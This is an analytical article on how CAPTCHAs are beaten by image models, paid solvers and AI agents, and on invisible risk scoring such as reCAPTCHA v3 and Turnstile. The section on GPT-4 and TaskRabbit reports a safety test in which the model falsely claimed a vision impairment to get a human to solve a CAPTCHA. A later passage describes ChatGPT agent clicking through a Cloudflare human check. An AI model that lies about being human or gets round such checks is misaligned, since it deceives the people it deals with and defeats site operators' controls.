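They also tried drawing a grid of coloured lines over the photographs, which cut the success rate of the best tagging service to 16%. Pictures of animals were an exception, because the software mistook the lines for a cage. They considered the grid a stopgap, since an attacker could learn to remove the lines. They also suggested altering the pixels in ways that people barely notice but that make a program mistake, for example, a school bus for an ostrich. They had not tested whether this would still work if an attacker processed the pictures first.

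### What the 100% figure counts

By 2024 most of the puzzles showed street scenes, and they took three forms. The first was a grid of nine separate photographs. In the second, each photograph the user clicked was replaced by a new one until no matches were left. The third was a single photograph cut into sixteen squares, and the user had to select every square that contained part of an object such as a motorcycle.

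Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of these CAPTCHAs, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The 70.78% reported in 2016 is the share of single challenges solved, whereas the 100% is the share of runs passed on Google's demonstration page, where each run continued until the program passed, however many challenges that took. If one right answer were always enough to pass, even the 2016 program would pass within five challenges 99.8% of the time.

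Only the later versions of the program, which changed network address between runs, reached 100%. When all the runs came from one address, the program got stuck after about twenty of them, and the researchers stopped it after nearly 200 challenges in a single run.

They then compared the program with a person under the same conditions, with a real user's cookies and browsing history loaded. The program faced 2.71 challenges per run on average and the person 3.50, with a median of two for both. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). So Google's service did not give the program noticeably more challenges than the person. The comparison is weak evidence for anything more, because it involved only one person and between 50 and 100 runs per set-up. The person also mostly got puzzles with replacement photographs, while the program mostly got the other two kinds. United Nations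 University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* describes the program as "outperforming actual humans", which the study does not establish.

Without mouse movements or a browsing history, the program faced an average of 19.2 challenges per run. Adding mouse movements cut the average to 8.4, and also adding the real user's cookies and history cut it to 2.7. The program's image recognition was the same throughout, so much of what Plesner and colleagues measured was how Google's software assessed the visitor's behaviour and history.

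### Why the grid was easy to learn

Plesner's program used YOLOv8, a freely available family of image-recognition models that can run on modest computers, so it needed no advance in machine vision. The puzzles drew on only 13 kinds of object, which meant the model had just 13 answers to learn for puzzles made of separate photographs. The researchers trained it on about 14,000 labelled pictures, nearly 12,000 of which came from an already published collection. For puzzles that cut one photograph into squares, they used the standard model without further training because it could already outline nine of the 13 kinds of object. The program skipped the other four.

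The trained model named the right kind of object in 82.4% of single photographs, which is close to Golle's figure, but the tasks differ. Choosing among 13 names is harder than choosing between two, and the grid only requires a yes or no for one kind of object at a time.

A designer could add more categories, but would face the same problem as Asirra's designers. The server needs labelled photographs to mark the answers, and users everywhere have to recognise the objects. Both requirements favour common objects such as cars and bicycles, which people have also photographed and labelled in huge numbers. Rare objects would be harder for a program to learn, but also harder for the designer to find pictures of and for users to recognise.

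Even that defence has mostly gone, because newer models can look for objects in these puzzles without being trained to do so. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) used two free models on an ordinary laptop. One scores how well a photograph matches a written phrase, and the other finds a named object and draws a box around it. Without extra training, they solved 58% of the challenges with separate photographs and 43.5% of those with a single photograph cut into squares. The second kind is harder partly because a box around a motorcycle also includes some empty road, so the program selects squares it should leave alone. It failed all 24 challenges that asked for crosswalks, which lie flat on the ground and which it could not box with confidence.

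Despite these modest rates, the program passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, with up to 20 challenges in each. Half of the successful sessions took no more than three challenges and 57 seconds.

The simple formula for repeated attempts predicts an even better result. At 43.5% per challenge, a program should fail twenty times in a row in only about one of 90,000 sessions, but this one failed in 37 of 500. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this to Google's risk analysis, which kept giving new puzzles to visitors it rated as suspicious. Wrong answers probably contributed too, since the program passed 99.5% of the sessions that had only separate photographs, but 86% to 88% of those in which at least half the challenges used cut-up photographs. Either way, the attempts were not independent, and one right answer was not always enough to pass.

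Sites still use the grid as a fallback, including when reCAPTCHA v3, Google's invisible successor to v2, cannot confirm that a visitor is human. The visitors most likely to be programs therefore get a puzzle that free software can solve.

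## Human solvers, paid and unpaid

A CAPTCHA that no longer stops programs still takes up people's time. Ordinary users spend a few seconds on each one because websites require it, and attackers can pay workers who solve them for a living. The cost to each side depends on how long a challenge takes and how much the solver's time is worth.

### How long people take

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, inspected 200 popular websites to see which CAPTCHAs people encounter. They then recruited 1,400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who solved 14,000 challenges in total. For comparison, they looked up the fastest published attack on each type. The ranges below cover different versions of a test and different study conditions.

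| Type of test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Turning or choosing an object | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

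The table doesn't fully support Searles and colleagues' conclusion that programs can beat people on both speed and accuracy across all these types. It has no program's result for the last type, and programs and people are close on reCAPTCHA's pictures. The attacks also date from different times, and some targeted other versions of the tests. The 99.8% for text, for example, was Google's own result on reCAPTCHA's old puzzles, which these participants never saw.

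The human accuracy figures for distorted text measure how often people agreed with each other. The researchers had no answer key, so they showed each picture to three people and counted how often at least two agreed. Average agreement was 65%, but it rose to 85% when they ignored capitalization. The checkbox figures show how often Google's software accepted a person on the click alone, which has little to do with the person's skill. They match the share of people whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, which was 85% on its easiest setting and 71% on its strictest.

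Older people took longer, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

The setting also affected how long people took to solve CAPTCHAs. Half of the 1,000 people in the main study knew they were there to solve them. The other half thought the study was about creating accounts, and had to solve a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. The second group took 26.7% longer on average.

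In a follow-up with 574 people, 174 (30%) quit before the end, even though they had a payment to lose. Those creating accounts were 2.2 times as likely to quit as those who had signed up just to solve CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of the account creators who quit left before solving even one. Some of this may be due to the account forms, which made the task more than twice as long. Doubling the pay halved the quitting rate among account creators but raised it by half among the others. With groups this small, the overall quitting rate is at best a rough guide to how many customers a real website would lose.

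### Adding up the hours

Unlike most web users, Mechanical Turk participants have agreed to take part in a study. To time people who had not, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, added reCAPTCHA v2 to a real service that students at the University of California, Irvine, used to create accounts or recover passwords. Over 13 months, more than 3,600 people solved over 9,000 challenges without knowing they were being timed. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and a picture puzzle took 10.4 seconds. Only about one session in five included pictures, so the average session took 3.53 seconds.

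From this they estimated how much time people had spent on reCAPTCHA v2 since its launch:

> 100 million sessions a day × 9 years × 3.53 seconds ≈ 1.16 trillion seconds ≈ 322 million hours.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are unreliable. The 100 million comes from a 2010 reCAPTCHA web page, published four years before v2 existed, and the researchers assumed the number never changed. They asked Google for data, but its lawyers refused. The 3.53 seconds comes from students, most of them young and on the campus network. The Mechanical Turk workers took roughly twice as long on the same kinds of challenge, and using their times would roughly double the total. The internet company Cloudflare puts the average time for a CAPTCHA at 32 seconds, nine times the students' figure.

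Searles and colleagues consider 322 million hours a generous lower bound, which seems reasonable if the number of sessions is roughly right. The paper's better-known figure, 819 million hours, also includes 497 million for the old text version of reCAPTCHA, although the introduction attributes the whole sum to v2.

They value the time at $7.50 an hour, which is roughly the US federal minimum wage and far more than attackers pay for the same work. At that rate, the 322 million hours are worth about $2.4 billion.

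### People who cannot pass

An average solving time excludes people who never solve the CAPTCHA. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, describes the groups affected in its draft note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021).

Blind people use screen readers, which read a page aloud but cannot read letters in a picture. Websites normally attach a written description to each picture, but a CAPTCHA's description would give the answer to every program that visited the page. W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore allow a site to leave out the answer if it labels the picture as a CAPTCHA and offers another version that relies on a different sense.

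This has not worked well in practice. In a 2024 survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, screen reader users still ranked CAPTCHAs as the worst accessibility problem on the web, according to accessibilite.public.lu's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025). WebAIM does not control who answers its surveys and cautions in *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) that respondents may not represent all screen reader users.

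Some people can see the challenge clearly but still fail it. Distorted letters are hard for people with dyslexia, and sums are hard for people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. Sliding a puzzle piece into place is hard for people without a steady hand. W3C also objects to any design that routinely expects several attempts, because repeated failure is a barrier for people with anxiety disorders and for many with learning disabilities.

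Many tests also exclude people who can't read and type English, or at least the Latin alphabet. Someone who normally reads Arabic or Thai may not recognise a distorted Latin letter, and may not have the right key to type it. Photographs remove the need to read and type distorted letters, but a grid of street scenes still requires users to know what a crosswalk or a fire hydrant looks like in the country where the photographs were taken.

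### Why audio did not solve the problem

The usual alternative for blind users is a recording of spoken letters, digits or words. Deafblind people can use neither the visual nor the audio version. The audio test is also harder for everyone else, because designers distort the voice and add background noise to defeat programs that can recognise clear speech. When Hotmail introduced an audio version, a reporter tried it on four people with good hearing, and none of them could understand it.

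Audio also has a disadvantage, W3C explains, because a recording keeps playing, whereas users can look at a picture for as long as they need. Anyone who misses a digit needs a replay, but many sites play a new challenge instead. A screen reader may also talk over the recording while the user types the answer.

Searles and colleagues cite average solving times of 28.4 seconds for audio CAPTCHAs and 9.8 seconds for text, from *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010). That study also found that eBay delivered nearly 1% of its CAPTCHAs as audio, which would come to almost 140,000 in the week studied. More recently, people passed existing audio CAPTCHAs on the first try only 61.9% of the time on average, according to *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

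Programs have solved audio challenges much more easily than visual ones. In 2017 a system called unCaptcha solved 85% of the audio challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA, in about five seconds each, using publicly available speech recognition. A site that accepts either version is only as secure as the weaker one, because a program can choose which to attempt. reCAPTCHA now sometimes withholds the audio version from visitors it flags as possibly automated, so a blind person flagged by mistake has no test they can take.

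### Buying the answers

In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the market for hired solvers from both sides. Over about five months they bought solutions from eight services. They also signed up as workers to see what jobs came in, and interviewed the owner of one service.

The services' median response time was 14 seconds, and at all but one of them 86% to 89% of the answers were right. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and workers received much less. Workers were offered as much as $10 per thousand in job advertisements in 2007, but by 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents and some earned 50 cents. At one service, the hundred best-paid workers earned an average of $106 in December 2009 and $47 the next month, after the service cut its bonuses.

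To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama and colleagues sent the services some CAPTCHAs of their own. One set spelled out digits as words in 21 languages, with instructions in the same language to enter the numerals. On average, the services solved 39% of the English ones and 35% of those in simplified Chinese, but far fewer in most other languages. Another set had instructions to enter the current time. Most workers retyped the instruction, but of the 1,583 who gave a readable time, 78% appeared to be in the time zone that covers China.

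The drop in accuracy on English words suggests a defence, since a test that requires knowing a language would be harder to outsource to workers abroad. But it would also turn away legitimate users who don't speak that language, and W3C already counts them among the people CAPTCHAs exclude.

Solving services soon took on new kinds of puzzle. Microsoft put Asirra, its test using photographs of cats and dogs, on one of its websites in December 2009, and five weeks later a solving service offered to solve it for double the usual price. Its workers were right only 46.5% of the time, compared with the 99.6% that Asirra's designers had reported for people, but customers did not have to pay for wrong answers.

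By 2010 hired people had largely displaced software, which the service owner had tried and called "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues show why. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of challenges. The same money would buy 20 million correct answers from workers at 50 cents per thousand, so the program has to make more than 65 million attempts before it becomes cheaper. A website that notices the attack can change its test long before then.

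The case for paying people instead of writing a solving program depends on how quickly a change of puzzle makes the program useless. Image models that need no retraining have weakened that case, and services now combine people and software. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) puts their prices between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

### What 100,000 accounts cost

Suppose a challenge takes ten seconds and an attacker pays $1 per thousand. A worker who never pauses solves 360 an hour and earns 36 cents, assuming the service passes on the whole price. If each account requires one challenge, 100,000 accounts cost the attacker $100 and take workers 278 hours. At the $7.50 an hour that Searles and colleagues use for ordinary users, those hours would be worth about $2,080. On each challenge, a legitimate user therefore spends time worth about twenty times what the attacker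 pays.

Even so, the price deters some attackers, which is why Motoyama and colleagues call a CAPTCHA an economic barrier. They give the example of email spam, citing an earlier estimate that one message advertising pharmaceuticals brings in about $0.00001 on average. At $1 per thousand solutions, a new email account costs the spammer a tenth of a cent, so it has to send 100 messages to cover its cost. If the email company closes the account before then, the spammer loses money.

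The same arithmetic gives these results over the range of prices in 2026:

| Price per thousand | Most a worker could earn in an hour | Cost of 100,000 accounts | Messages to break even, per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3.6 cents | $10 | 10 |
| $1 | 36 cents | $100 | 100 |
| $5 | $1.80 | $500 | 500 |

The revenue figure is old and comes from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the last column is only an illustration. It still shows that as prices fall, the email company has to catch the spammer sooner and the CAPTCHA provides less of the protection. At the lowest price, people would earn so little per hour that software is probably doing most of the solving.

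Better puzzles cannot keep hired workers out, because the workers are human. A correct answer shows that a person took part, but not that this person wanted the account or will use it. Any proof of being human that its holder could sell would have the same problem.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In March 2023, news outlets reported that an AI model had hired a person to get past a CAPTCHA. Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker it was visually impaired* (2023) said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had "tricked" the worker. The story came from a safety test by ARC Evals, a group that examines what AI models could do if they acted on their own. The transcript, which the group later published in *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the model had a lot of help.

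Hiring someone was the testers' idea. They told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, because it could not process images or sound, and instructed it to hire a person to open an account with a solving service. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so it wrote out each action, and a researcher carried it out by hand and typed back what the page showed.

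The worker opened the account without trouble. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and tried to delegate it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted this step and replaced it with one noting that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then went back to the worker, sent a screenshot and got the answer, but the website presented a second challenge.

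The worker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. Nobody had suggested this lie, which was plausible because these puzzles do shut out many people with poor sight.

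The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone to finish a task, but weak evidence that it could have organised the scheme alone. The attempt cost $28.64, enough to buy more than 28,000 CAPTCHA solutions at $1 per thousand. The worker sent the second answer, but the challenge had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it, and the researcher ended the test there.

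## Invisible risk scores, reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile

Hired workers can solve almost any puzzle a website sets, but a website can instead judge a visit by the traces it leaves, such as the browser's technical details and the way the pointer moves. Google's checkbox already worked partly this way in 2014, with a grid of photographs as a further test when the result was uncertain. In autumn 2018 Google launched reCAPTCHA v3, which has neither the checkbox nor the photographs. A script on the page collects evidence, which Google turns into a risk score, and the visitor sees at most a small logo in the corner.

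reCAPTCHA v3 is not a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition, because Google keeps the scoring method secret and the score does not depend on a hard AI problem.

### How a website gets a score

Google describes the procedure for website developers in *reCAPTCHA v3*:

1. The website adds Google's script to its pages and links it to particular actions, such as logging in or buying something. Each action has a name.
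2. When a visitor takes one of these actions, the script obtains a token from Google, which is a string of characters that stands for this one assessment.
3. The visitor's browser passes the token to the website's server, and the server asks Google to verify it.
4. Google returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0, along with the name of the action, the time and the name of the website that the token came from.
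5. The server compares the score with a threshold that the website has chosen, and decides what to do.

A score of 1.0 means the visit is very likely legitimate, and 0.0 means it very likely came from a program. Google does not define the values in between, so 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the visitor is a person. Google sends the score to the website's server, not the browser, so a program cannot alter it on the way. Google also tells websites to check the name of the action, because a program might otherwise get a good score by visiting the home page and then use that token for a login.

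The default threshold is 0.5. Google suggests running v3 for a while without acting on the scores, because the system learns from each website's traffic and its early scores may differ from later ones. It also advises against blocking low-scoring visitors outright. A website might instead ask a low-scoring visitor who is logging in to confirm by email, or hold a risky comment for a moderator.

### How Turnstile differs

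Cloudflare launched Turnstile, its own replacement for puzzles, in September 2022. SiliconANGLE (2022) described it as a series of background tests that become more demanding if the visitor behaves strangely. Cloudflare's documentation lists several of these tests. One is proof of work, a calculation that takes a little processor time, which is barely noticeable on a single visit but adds up over millions of visits. Proof of space uses memory or storage in the same way. Turnstile also checks which functions the browser offers to web pages and looks for quirks in how it performs them, because a program posing as a browser may get the details wrong.

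Other evidence comes from the connection. According to Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* (2025), Turnstile processes the visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself and a "TLS fingerprint", the pattern of settings a browser uses to open an encrypted connection. A script that identifies itself as Chrome may open the connection with settings Chrome never uses. Cloudflare says Turnstile does not read what people type into forms.

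A website can hide Turnstile completely, show a box that needs no click, or let Cloudflare decide which visitors have to tick the box. Turnstile then issues a token, which the website's server has to verify, as the rival vendor captcha.eu stresses. The token is either valid or not, so Cloudflare decides how much evidence is enough, whereas a website using reCAPTCHA v3 can change its score threshold.

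### Behaviour, browser, network and account history

Products of this kind combine many clues. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026), a Japanese article on whether AI agents will make CAPTCHAs disappear, lists browser fingerprints, cookie history, connection details, the frequency of visits and patterns of use. MakeUseOf's *Google’s ReCAPTCHAs Also Capture Your Private Information* adds the browser's plug-ins and the type of device. These clues fall into four groups, each of which can count against some real people:

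| Evidence | Examples | What it can show | People it may count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Pointer movements, typing rhythm | How someone is operating the page now | People who use only a keyboard |
| Browser | Version, plug-ins, graphics functions | Whether the software is what it claims to be | People with rare or privacy-protecting browsers |
| Network | Network address, TLS fingerprint, number of requests | Where the visit comes from, and how many others do | People on a VPN or a shared connection |
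| Account history | Cookies, a signed-in account | What the same browser or account did before | People who delete cookies or have a new device |

Only behaviour is direct evidence of who is operating the browser at a given moment. A genuine browser rules out the simplest scripts, and an old account suggests that a person used it normally in the past. Both facts remain true even if a program takes over the browser and the account.

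Programs can imitate human behaviour, however. Ousat and colleagues cite two attacks that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In 2019, one program learned pointer movements that earned a passing v3 score 97.4% of the time, in a simplified set-up that treated the page as a grid. Another trained for months on real interactions and reached up to 99.6%. Verdict cites the 2019 attack and treats the matter as settled, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a simplified set-up. The attacks do show that natural-looking pointer movements are weak evidence that a visitor is human.

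### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a website gets 100,000 visits, 20,000 from programs and 80,000 from people. With the threshold at 0.5, the system blocks 90% of the automated visits (18,000) and wrongly blocks 2% of the human visits (1,600). It admits the remaining 2,000 automated visits and 78,400 human visits. About one in twelve of the blocked visits is from a person.

The website can lower the threshold to spare more people or raise it to stop more programs. In this invented example, the results might be:

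| Threshold | Programs caught | People rejected | Programs blocked | People blocked | Programs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.5% | 15,000 | 400 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 8% | 19,200 | 6,400 | 800 |

Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 blocks 3,000 more programs and 1,200 more people. Moving on to 0.7 blocks only 1,200 more programs and another 4,800 people. A higher threshold is worth having only if

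> extra programs blocked × harm done by each > extra people blocked × cost of losing each.

The second move is therefore worthwhile only if admitting a program does more than four times as much harm as turning away a person. That might be true of a bank worried about stolen passwords, but probably not of a shop that wants sales.

The right threshold also depends on the share of visits that are automated. Suppose only 2% of the 100,000 visits are automated, and a threshold of 0.5 still blocks 90% of programs and 2% of people. The system then blocks 1,800 programs and 1,960 people, so more than half of the visitors it blocks are human. This can happen to a website that copies another's threshold, even if the scores are equally accurate on both.

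A website turns away fewer real people if it responds to low scores with something milder than blocking. If the first website asks its low-scoring visitors to confirm by email, and 95% of the 1,600 people do so, it loses 80 of them. Some of the 18,000 programs will have working email addresses too, so this protects the website less than blocking would.

The operator of a real website does not know the figures in the table, because a program with a high score looks like a person in the site's records, and a rejected person may leave. Reports of automated traffic have a similar limitation, according to Fortune (2026), since detectors can measure only programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that websites use their own records of user behaviour to judge whether a score was accurate. For payments, Google Cloud's *Best practices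 for protection from automated threats* recommends reporting purchases that turn out to be fraudulent.

A website can identify some false acceptances from such reports, but it learns much less about false rejections because it can't see what would have happened after a purchase it blocked. The trial period that Google suggests helps because the website lets low-scoring visitors in and can see what they do.

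### How common scoring is

Ousat and colleagues inspected the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four services. They found at least one on 35,786, or about 10%:

| Service | Websites | Share of those with a service |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% |
| Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

The 10% is a lower bound, because websites often put these checks only on sign-up or payment pages, which the researchers did not visit. Google recommends running v3 in the background of ordinary pages as well as on forms, so a search of landing pages is more likely to find v3 than a service used only on forms. The 67% could therefore be too high. Even so, v3 has a large lead, and invisible scoring is now a standard way for websites to screen visitors.

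### What the verdicts depend on

Scoring has made hired solvers less useful. Ousat and colleagues bought solutions from seven services, which succeeded every time against reCAPTCHA v2 but only 23% of the time on average against v3. A service can solve a v2 puzzle and send back the result, but a v3 score depends on the visit that produced the token. A 23% success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and the best service reached 63%.

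Less encouragingly for websites, the study's main result was that verdicts were generally linked more closely to trusted accounts and browsers than to human-like behaviour. Once a program had that trust, v3 added no measurable cost to its further attempts.

The result does not show how Google weighs its evidence. The researchers tested only desktop Chrome on their own test websites, and Google can change its scoring at any time. The result also does not necessarily contradict the earlier attacks that succeeded by imitating pointer movements, because those attacks targeted v3 at other times and in other settings.

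Ousat and colleagues identify a problem that better scoring would not remove. The system must let ordinary people earn trust without effort, or it will reject too many of them. But an attacker can then acquire the same kind of trust and use it many times. Ousat's team recommends tying trust to something harder to transfer, such as a particular device.

@IT reports that Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents, describes the change as a move from asking whether a visitor is human to asking whether it can be trusted. Browserbase has a commercial interest in websites accepting agents, but its description fits the evidence, since a v3 score is more an estimate of risk than a test of whether the visitor is human.

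### A vendor's comparison of detectors

In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, the company Roundtable compared its own detector, Proof of Human, with reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile, hCaptcha's mostly invisible mode and FingerprintJS Pro, which identifies browsers by their technical details. Roundtable used three kinds of bot, namely simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents, to attempt five tasks, such as signing up for an account and writing a product review. Each kind of bot attempted each task ten times, so each detector faced 150 automated sessions.

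Roundtable's product detected 87% of the bot sessions, Google's 69% and Cloudflare's 33%, according to Roundtable's August 2025 launch page on Product Hunt. A third of the sessions came from simple scripts, so a detector could score 33% by catching all of those and nothing else.

Roundtable attributes the gap to whether each product examines behaviour. Its bots typed at an unnaturally even pace, never corrected anything and clicked with perfect precision. It says its own product, Google's and hCaptcha's all examine behaviour, while Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro rely mainly on the device and the network. But the five products differ in many other ways, so their ranking cannot show that examining behaviour caused the gap. And Cloudflare says some of Turnstile's tests check for human behaviour.

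A more basic problem, which Roundtable acknowledges, is that the comparison included no people. A detector that called every visitor a program would have scored 100%. In the invented example above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the detection rate from 90% to 96% but also turns away 4,800 more people. Without false rejection rates, readers can't tell whether a detector with a higher score is more accurate or just stricter.

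The hCaptcha figure also overstates detection, because Roundtable counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the agent didn't solve. Many agents declined to try, and Roundtable notes that most could easily have passed.

### The privacy objection

A scoring system that uses account history favours visitors it can recognise. Google can check the history of a browser with an old Google cookie, but a browser that deletes its cookies every evening has no such history the next morning, much like a newly started program. According to Knibbs, two security researchers claimed in 2019 that having a Google cookie affected v3's score, and the results in *Broken Gates* make this more plausible. If they are right, people who try harder to avoid tracking are more likely to get a low score.

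Scoring may also create more data about users. In her 2019 Fast Company report, *Google's new reCAPTCHA has a dark side*, Schwab pointed out that v3 is likely to run on every page of a website. Google could therefore receive data about each page a signed-in user visits there, with only the small logo to indicate it.

Turnstile does not require an account, but hiding information to protect one's privacy can count against a visitor there too. In a 2026 complaint on hacktivis.me, a user of a less common browser describes failing Turnstile's test because the browser concealed details of its graphics system. Cloudflare explained in an error message that blocking or randomising such details makes a browser "look like a bot trying to hide its identity". Programs posing as ordinary browsers fake the same details, so it doesn't follow that Cloudflare can only want them for tracking, as the user concludes.

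Not every privacy tool has this effect. In a forum discussion of the complaint, *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, another user reports that the privacy-focused Mullvad Browser passes Cloudflare's checks with all its protections on. An earlier report in Mozilla's bug tracker described Firefox users who failed Cloudflare's checks with fingerprinting protection on, though the checks later began to accept them again. These individual reports do not show how often such failures happen. *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* describes a way to measure how many CAPTCHAs people see, which Firefox's developers built because they suspected that privacy settings strongly affect the number.

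The vendors reply that they collect the data for security. Google Cloud says it uses reCAPTCHA data only to run and secure the service, and not for personalised advertising. Cloudflare says that Turnstile's signals cannot directly identify anyone and that it does not use them to profile people. It uses them to protect the website a person is visiting and also to improve Turnstile.

Google has also changed its legal role. European data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Sheik (2026), a Google staff member, announced on the company's security forum that Google would become a processor for reCAPTCHA on 2 April 2026, with each website as the controller. heise online's *No more data collection frenzy* describes the change as a welcome shift of power towards website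 operators. The law firm Scheja & Partners considers the change only a clarification and doubts that it settles whether using reCAPTCHA is lawful.

These replies cover how the data is used, but not the complaint that people who allow tracking get better scores. A promise not to use cookies for advertising doesn't raise the score of someone who has deleted them. The vendors' better defence is that a person hiding from trackers and a program hiding from detectors can look the same, so a system that relies on these clues has to treat them alike. The website can still offer low-scoring visitors another way in, such as a code sent by email, but they then have to share their email address.

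## AI agents facing existing CAPTCHAs

Most of the solving programs described so far worked on one kind of puzzle. Plesner and colleagues' program for Google's image grids could recognise 13 kinds of object but would have been useless on warped letters. A website could defeat such a solver by switching puzzles, and the attacker then needed a new one. General-purpose AI models have weakened this defence because they can read an unfamiliar instruction and work out what to do. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-Hard?*, a paper by Teoh, Lin and colleagues for the August 2025 USENIX Security conference, describes a single solver for visual CAPTCHAs in general, built around a model that handles both pictures and text.

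Some tools use a general model for only part of the job. United Nations University describes one that sends a picture of Google's grid to a model such as GPT or Claude, gets back a list of squares and clicks them, in two or three seconds. Its programmer still had to write the code that finds the grid and clicks the squares. An AI agent doesn't need new code for each puzzle, because the same model looks at the screen, chooses whether to click, drag or type, does so, and checks the result.

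### Where a sliding puzzle can go wrong

A common sliding puzzle shows a photograph with a piece missing. The user drags a handle along a track, which moves the piece across the photograph, and lets go when it fills the gap. An agent has to get through these steps:

1. It finds the puzzle on the page and reads the instruction. On a crowded page, it may click a button that has nothing to do with the puzzle.
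2. It works out where the gap is, which is harder if the surrounding part of the photograph has little contrast.
3. It converts that position into a distance to drag the handle. An agent can see the gap correctly and still get the distance wrong.
4. It presses on the handle, moves the pointer and releases. If it presses slightly to one side of the handle, nothing moves.
5. It looks at the result and corrects the position. Some agents repeat the same failed movement instead.
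6. It submits the answer and checks whether the page accepted it. An agent that loses track may submit too early, or keep working on a puzzle it has already finished.

Song and colleagues saw failures throughout this chain when they tested agents for HLL, the benchmark in which leading models read nearly all the distorted text. The weaker models misread the picture. Mid-ranked models often identified the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place, and the strongest mostly failed on puzzles that required several moves in the right order.

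The dragging step depends heavily on precision. Suppose an agent's drags miss by up to 10 pixels in either direction, with every error equally likely. The agent passes half the time if the puzzle accepts errors of up to 5 pixels, but a fifth of the time if the limit is 2 pixels, although it understands the puzzle just as well. HLL's harder sliding puzzles have a smaller handle and a tighter limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 65% of the harder ones, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92% to zero.

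### The tests of 2025

In May 2025, agents were still poor at this kind of puzzle. For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliding puzzles, counting dice and clicking icons in a given order. They made their own because commercial CAPTCHAs are not open for researchers to copy, and left out distorted text and simple image recognition as too easy. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and the next best, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 25.0%.

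The agents' scores are imprecise because each agent attempted each CAPTCHA type only once. A score of 40% means eight puzzles out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The paper's table of which model solved which type lists only seven for o3. Even 64% would be far below the human score, so the gap is real.

No model solved the sliding puzzle. In the attempt that Luo and colleagues examined, o3 identified the goal but could not work out and make the exact movement. In another failed attempt, it relied on image file names and text in the page's code instead of the pictures. It also broke tasks into more steps than people did. For a puzzle that required clicking four icons in order, a person's breakdown had three steps (read the order, find the icons, click them). o3's breakdown of a similar puzzle had five, including memorising the order and checking the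 page after each click.

Cost was another obstacle. The o3 agent's run through the 20 puzzles cost $66.40, or $8.30 for each puzzle it solved. For $8.30, a solving service that charges $1 per thousand would have supplied about 8,300 answers. An attacker in 2025 therefore had little reason to use a general agent only to get past CAPTCHAs. Agents that visited websites were likely to be doing something else for a user, such as shopping or filling in a form.

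OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attracted attention in July 2025 when it reached a Cloudflare check during a user's task and clicked the box marked "Verify you are human". It explained in its running commentary that the click was necessary to prove it was not a bot. This is little evidence of its ability to solve puzzles, because Cloudflare did not show one. Cloudflare must have found the agent's browser and connection acceptable.

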